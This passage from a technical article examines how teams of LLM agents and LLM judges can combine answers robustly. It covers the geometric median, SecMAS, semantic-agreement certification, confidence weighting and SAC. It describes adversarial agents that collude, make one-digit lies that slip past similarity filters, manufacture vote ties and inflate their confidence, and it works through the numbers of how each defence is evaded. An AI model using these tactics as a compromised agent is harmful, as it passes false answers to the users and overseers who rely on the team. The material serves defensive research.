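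In their version of Huber's model, each judge has some probability of failing on any given answer, independently of the other judges, so a judge can be reliable on most answers and useless on a few. A working judge's scores are noisy but right on average, while a failing judge's scores can be anything. The average failure probability across the panel must be below one half. Failures happen in practice when a model produces malformed output and the software records a zero for every criterion. The 13 judges in the study failed in this way on 0.6% of the answers in one dataset and 3.4% in another, where the smallest judge failed on 33%.

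The geometric median's guarantee holds whatever the failing judges report. If at least a fraction 1 − α of the score lists are within distance r of the truth, and α is below one half, then the geometric median is within r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of the truth. When one judge in three fails, this bound is about 1.15r. The guarantee doesn't apply when two in three fail. It is also weak if the working judges share a bias, such as overrating long answers, because their scores are then all far from the truth and r is large.

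Acharya and colleagues collected scores from judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters and compared the rules on panels of three. They replaced a random share of the scores, up to 50%, and measured how far each rule's result was from reference scores that came from people or from GPT-4.

| What replaced the judges' scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher |
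| Random noise around the reference scores | The mean did slightly better |
| Zeros, or the reference scores turned upside down | The two rules' errors differed by at most about 0.3 |
| The lowest or highest score on each criterion, at random | The geometric median's error was 19% lower for one panel at a 30% corruption rate |
| Numbers that were mostly far outside the scale | The mean's error was ten to a thousand times as large |

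The mean had a small advantage with random noise, which is unsurprising because averaging works well when errors are unbiased. All the rules became more accurate as the share of noisy scores grew, probably because the noisy scores were closer to the reference than the judges' own scores.

The geometric median's largest gain over the mean depends on scores outside the allowed scale. With 40% of the scores corrupted on one dataset, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2, although the scale ran only from 0 to 4. Software can easily clip such scores to the nearest end of the scale. If two judges give 3 and a third gives 1,000, the mean is about 335. Clipping the third score to 4 lowers the mean to 3.33, close to the median of 3.

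After clipping, no score can be more than 4 points from the truth on any criterion, so even the plain mean would do better than the geometric median did without clipping. Most of the 540-fold difference between the rules would therefore disappear. The out-of-range numbers in this test came from a very wide distribution centred 10 points above the reference score. If the reference score is 2, clipping turns roughly three quarters of them into 4 and a fifth into 0. In the most similar test with scores inside the scale, which used random extremes, the geometric median reduced the error from about 1.45 to 1.18, a worthwhile but much smaller improvement.

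The geometric median's error of 9.2 also shows the limits of a panel of three. If each judge fails independently 40% of the time, at least two of the three fail on 35% of answers, and no rule of this kind can protect the result on those answers. At a failure rate of 3.4%, two or more judges fail on only 0.3% of answers, while exactly one fails on about 9%. A robust rule is useful when only one judge fails, but if that judge's output is visibly malformed, the collector can leave it out instead of recording zeros. The geometric median matters most when failures look like ordinary scores, as when a judge gives top marks to everything.

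### Choosing the most typical text

Instead of having judges score every answer, a collector can look for the answer that most resembles the others. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

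Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, use this measure in a rule called SecMAS. It closely resembles Krum, which picks the report nearest to its neighbours. Given m answers to the same question, of which at most f are malicious, SecMAS does the following:

1. Compute the similarity between every pair of answers.
2. For each answer, add up its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers most like it.
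3. Output the answer with the highest total.

With ten agents and f = 2, each answer is scored by its similarity to six neighbours. If two colluders submit the same text, their answers have a similarity of 1 to each other, but the other five neighbours of each must be honest answers.

The guarantee assumes that honest answers are usually close to the correct one. For any ε between 0 and 1, an honest answer's similarity to the correct answer must exceed 1 − ε, except with probability at most exp(−ε²/2σ²), where σ describes how much honest answers vary. Then the chosen answer's similarity exceeds 1 − C²ε, except with probability at most m·exp(−ε²/2σ²), where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

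For ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10. If honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.99 to the correct answer, the chosen answer has a similarity of at least 0.90. If honest answers reach only 0.90, the bound falls to about −0.02, which is almost uninformative. In the experiments without attacks, the agent team's final answers had an average similarity of only 0.80 to 0.84 to the reference answers. If individual honest answers are no closer than that, the guarantee is practically useless, and the evidence for SecMAS is its test results.

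Wang and colleagues built teams with a manager and four groups of ten agents, each group with its own role. The agents ran on six models and worked on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Two agents in one group were malicious. The attacker used language models to draft false answers, test them on a copy of the team and revise them over 15 rounds.

When the attacker knew the honest answers, the rule and the manager's model, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing rules. Against SecMAS it succeeded on at most about 2% of tasks, even though the attacker had tailored it to that rule. An attacker who knew none of these things still caused a manager that summarised all the answers to give wrong final answers on 61% of news tasks.

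SecMAS failed when the collector assumed one malicious agent and there were two. Assuming three or four worked well and hardly affected the quality of the answers, so, as with the trimmed mean, it is safer to guess high. But a higher guess weakens the formal guarantee. With ten agents and f = 4, C² rises to 25.

The tasks were easy for honest agents. Without an attack, the grader found no wrong final answers from teams using SecMAS, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when several honest agents make the same mistake. The rule's premise then fails, and the most typical answer may be wrong even without an adversary. A single model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote the tasks and reference answers, graded the results and ran some of the agents.

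### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Suppose the honest sources in the nine-source example write that a bridge can carry about 100 tonnes, and an adversary writes the same sentence with 1000 in place of 100. The false report is an obvious outlier as a number, but its text differs by only one character, so an embedding model may place it very close to the honest reports. Likewise, "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" differ by only one word.

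Such an answer could even score higher than the honest ones. Suppose two of ten agents collude, and each honest answer has a similarity of 0.84 to the correct text. If the honest answers differ from that text in unrelated directions, their similarity to one another is only about 0.84², or 0.71. The colluders both submit the correct text with one digit changed, which barely affects its embedding, so their answers have a similarity of 1 to each other and about 0.84 to each honest answer.

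A colluder's score under SecMAS is then 1 + 5 × 0.84 = 5.2. An honest answer's six nearest neighbours are the two colluders and four honest answers, so it scores only 2 × 0.84 + 4 × 0.71 = 4.5, and SecMAS picks the false text. This does not violate the guarantee, because the chosen text is close to the correct one in the embedding.

The experiments did not test this kind of lie. When the attacker wanted a particular false answer, that answer differed substantially from the truth, and when any wrong answer would do, the search favoured answers further from the truth. The near-zero success rates therefore apply to large lies. A safer design would extract the number or yes/no verdict into a separate field and combine the values by median or vote.

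Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, studied lies that do not change the verdict. In their experiments, ten agents, two of them adversarial, decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and each wrote a rationale. In one set of attacks, the adversaries gave the same verdict as the largest group of honest agents and cited only real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning in their rationales.

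The honest rationales varied so much that the attacks did not stand out. Half of the honest rationales lay more than 30 degrees from their geometric median, and a tenth lay more than 57 degrees away. The attacks typically lay 33 to 49 degrees away. A cutoff that keeps most honest rationales therefore lets most attacks through, and 90% of the most evasive attacks fell within the 37-degree cutoff the researchers used. Baruch and colleagues' attack on machine-learning gradients works for the same reason, because the adversary only needs to make changes smaller than the normal variation among honest reports.

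Simple word-matching detected these attacks much better than a sentence-embedding model did. When each method's threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of honest answers, the embedding model caught between 0% and 8% of the attacks, depending on their type, while word-matching caught between 38% and 80%. Word-matching also gives the same result on every machine. The embeddings differed very slightly between two computing environments, which is enough to break a protocol that requires honest members to sign identical records.

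The format of the answers mattered even more. When Xu and colleagues required a stricter format, the spread of the honest answers fell by a factor of 20, while the attacks stayed about as far away as before, so the two could be separated. The test covered only eight tasks and three formats, but it suggests that a collector should standardise the answers before looking for a better filter.

### What agreement on meaning adds to a vote

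Xu and colleagues also proved that a group cannot safely make more decisions by checking that agents agree in meaning than by checking only that they agree on a verdict. This holds at least when both methods must guarantee that the result matches the most common verdict among the honest agents.

With ten agents, two of them adversarial, a verdict is guaranteed to have the most honest votes if it leads the runner-up by at least three, because it stays ahead even without two adversarial votes. The guarantee based on meaning requires at least seven agents to give the same verdict for similar reasons. If seven agree, at most three can support any other verdict, so the lead is at least four. Any case that passes the test of meaning therefore also passes the simpler test of votes. In the experiment, the two methods decided the same tasks. Both decided 72% of tasks when the adversaries answered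 without seeing the honest answers, and 64% when the adversaries saw them first.

A flaw in the protocol shows why the vote margin matters. On one climate claim, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. Both adversaries joined the three, producing a 5–5 tie. The protocol broke ties in favour of "supports", and the five rationales on that side were similar enough to pass its check, so it certified the verdict that most honest agents had rejected.

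Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevents this attack and barely reduces the share of tasks decided, which fell from 90% to 88% when the adversaries answered first and stayed at 92% when they answered last. The requirement does not guarantee an honest result, because two adversaries can also create a one-vote lead.

Recording the meaning also helps when a privacy policy requires the team to delete its texts and an auditor later has to decide whether a statement faithfully reflects what the agents agreed. A record of only the verdict doesn't help if the reasoning has changed. With a compressed record of the meaning, the auditor ranked a faithful statement above a substituted one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which makes the record useful evidence but far from reliable proof.

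### When the outlier knows something

Similarity rules assume that honest agents have seen roughly the same evidence, but many teams divide the work so that agents see different evidence. Suppose eight agents read a bridge's design documents and conclude that it is safe, while a ninth reads the latest inspection report and learns that a main support has cracked. Both SecMAS and a majority vote would discard the ninth agent's answer because it differs from the others.

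Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested teams of AI agents on questions whose evidence was split among several agents. The specialists sent the coordinator their internal working memory as well as short messages. Removing one essential specialist changed 10 of 21 answers that the team had originally got right. A filter that rejects unusual reports could do the same damage, because a specialist is valuable for having information that the others lack.

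If the coordinator instead always defers to a specialist who claims exclusive evidence, a compromised agent can get its answer accepted just by inventing an inspection report. The server has the same problem when a hospital sends an unusual report, which may reflect either different patients or an attack.

One solution is to give the same evidence to several agents and compare only their answers. SecMAS works this way, since the agents in each group share a role and a task. Its guarantee requires at least 2f + 2 agents per group, where f is the number of malicious agents tolerated in any group, so a team with four roles needs 24 agents to tolerate two malicious ones in any group. The agents in a group must also get that evidence through separate routes.

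If only one agent can see the evidence, adding more agents in the same role does not help. The coordinator could instead ask for the report itself and verify where it came from, which is often easier than deciding which agent to trust.

### Confidence that agents state themselves

A collector can also weight agents' votes by their confidence, as in CP-WBFT, a 2025 method for teams of language models. Its developers reported that it tolerated six bad agents out of seven. The classical limit for seven agents without signed messages is two bad agents, and even a majority vote counted by a trusted collector withstands only three.

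The result is consistent with these limits, because the bad agents were mostly just weaker models. They reported their confidence honestly, and the test used a small, selected set of questions with checkable answers. Under those conditions, confidence is good evidence of who is right. Suppose one strong agent is 95% sure of yes and six weak agents are each 60% sure of no. If those figures are accurate and the errors are independent, the logarithmic weights from crowdsourcing give the strong agent 2.94 and the six weak agents 2.43 in total, so the answer should be yes.

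An adversary can state any confidence. Suppose the collector receives the same seven reports, but the agent claiming 95% is adversarial and the other six are honest. Strong validity now requires the group to answer no, because every honest agent did. If the six are adversarial instead, it requires yes. The collector sees the same reports in both cases, so no rule can satisfy strong validity in both. A rule that lets one confident agent overrule six others may work when the six are weak, but it fails when the confident agent is adversarial and the six are honest.

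Lee and colleagues found that one adversary that always claimed full confidence cut CP-WBFT's accuracy on a test of commonsense questions from 69.0% to 14.3%. Such a claim would have even more influence under logarithmic weighting, which gives infinite weight to an agent that claims full confidence.

If a separate model estimates each agent's confidence, an agent can't set its own score directly, but an adversary can still write an answer that looks convincing. Wang and colleagues tested both self-stated and model-estimated confidence by having the manager pick the answer with the highest confidence. Two of the ten agents were malicious. Attacks prepared against self-stated confidence produced wrong final answers 83% of the time when a trained model estimated the confidence. Attacks prepared against the trained model worked 94% of the time when agents stated their own confidence.

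### Answers judged by the receiver

In Lee and colleagues' own method, SAC, the receiving agent ignores what senders claim about their answers and relies on its own scores. Suppose an agent assumes at most two bad neighbours, scores its own answer 0.6 and scores five others 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. It discards the two lowest, which both score below its own answer, and revises its answer using the other three. SAC's accuracy was 69.5% in the commonsense test where CP-WBFT's fell to 14.3%.

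SAC also needs fewer links between agents than the classical method of discarding the highest and lowest numbers. Xu and colleagues say SAC works on (f + 1)-robust networks, while the classical method needs (2f + 1)-robust ones. One likely reason is that a liar's number can be too high or too low, so the classical method must trim both ends, whereas SAC trims only the answers that score badly. Seven fully connected agents form a 4-robust network, which allows three adversaries under SAC but only one under the classical method's robustness condition.

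This higher tolerance depends on the receivers being good judges. If a receiver gives a false answer a score of 0.9, it keeps the answer and may adopt it. Scoring is easiest when the receiver can check the answer, for example by running a program or substituting a solution into an equation. It is much harder when the sender has evidence that the receiver cannot see. Acharya and colleagues also note that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. An agent with this bias might discard answers better than its own.

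DecentLLMs uses a separate panel of evaluators to judge the answers. Each evaluator scores every answer on several criteria, the geometric median combines the evaluators' scores, and the highest-scoring answer wins. The median protects the result against a minority of bad evaluators, but a false answer can still win if most of the honest evaluators score it highly.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controlled two of the ten agents in a group but none of the evaluators. Simple attacks, such as telling a model to write a false answer, succeeded against DecentLLMs at most 15% of the time. When the attacker knew the rule, the honest answers and the manager's model, and could use a copy of the system to test and revise its answers, it caused wrong final answers on 90% to 94% of tasks. Tests that use only weak models or simple attacks can therefore make a method look much safer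 than it is.

SecMAS resisted these attacks because a false answer had to resemble the honest ones, not just score well with a judge. A system could combine the two requirements by first discarding answers unlike the rest and then scoring those that remain. An answer with one wrong digit might still pass both tests, unless a judge checks that digit against something other than the agents' answers.
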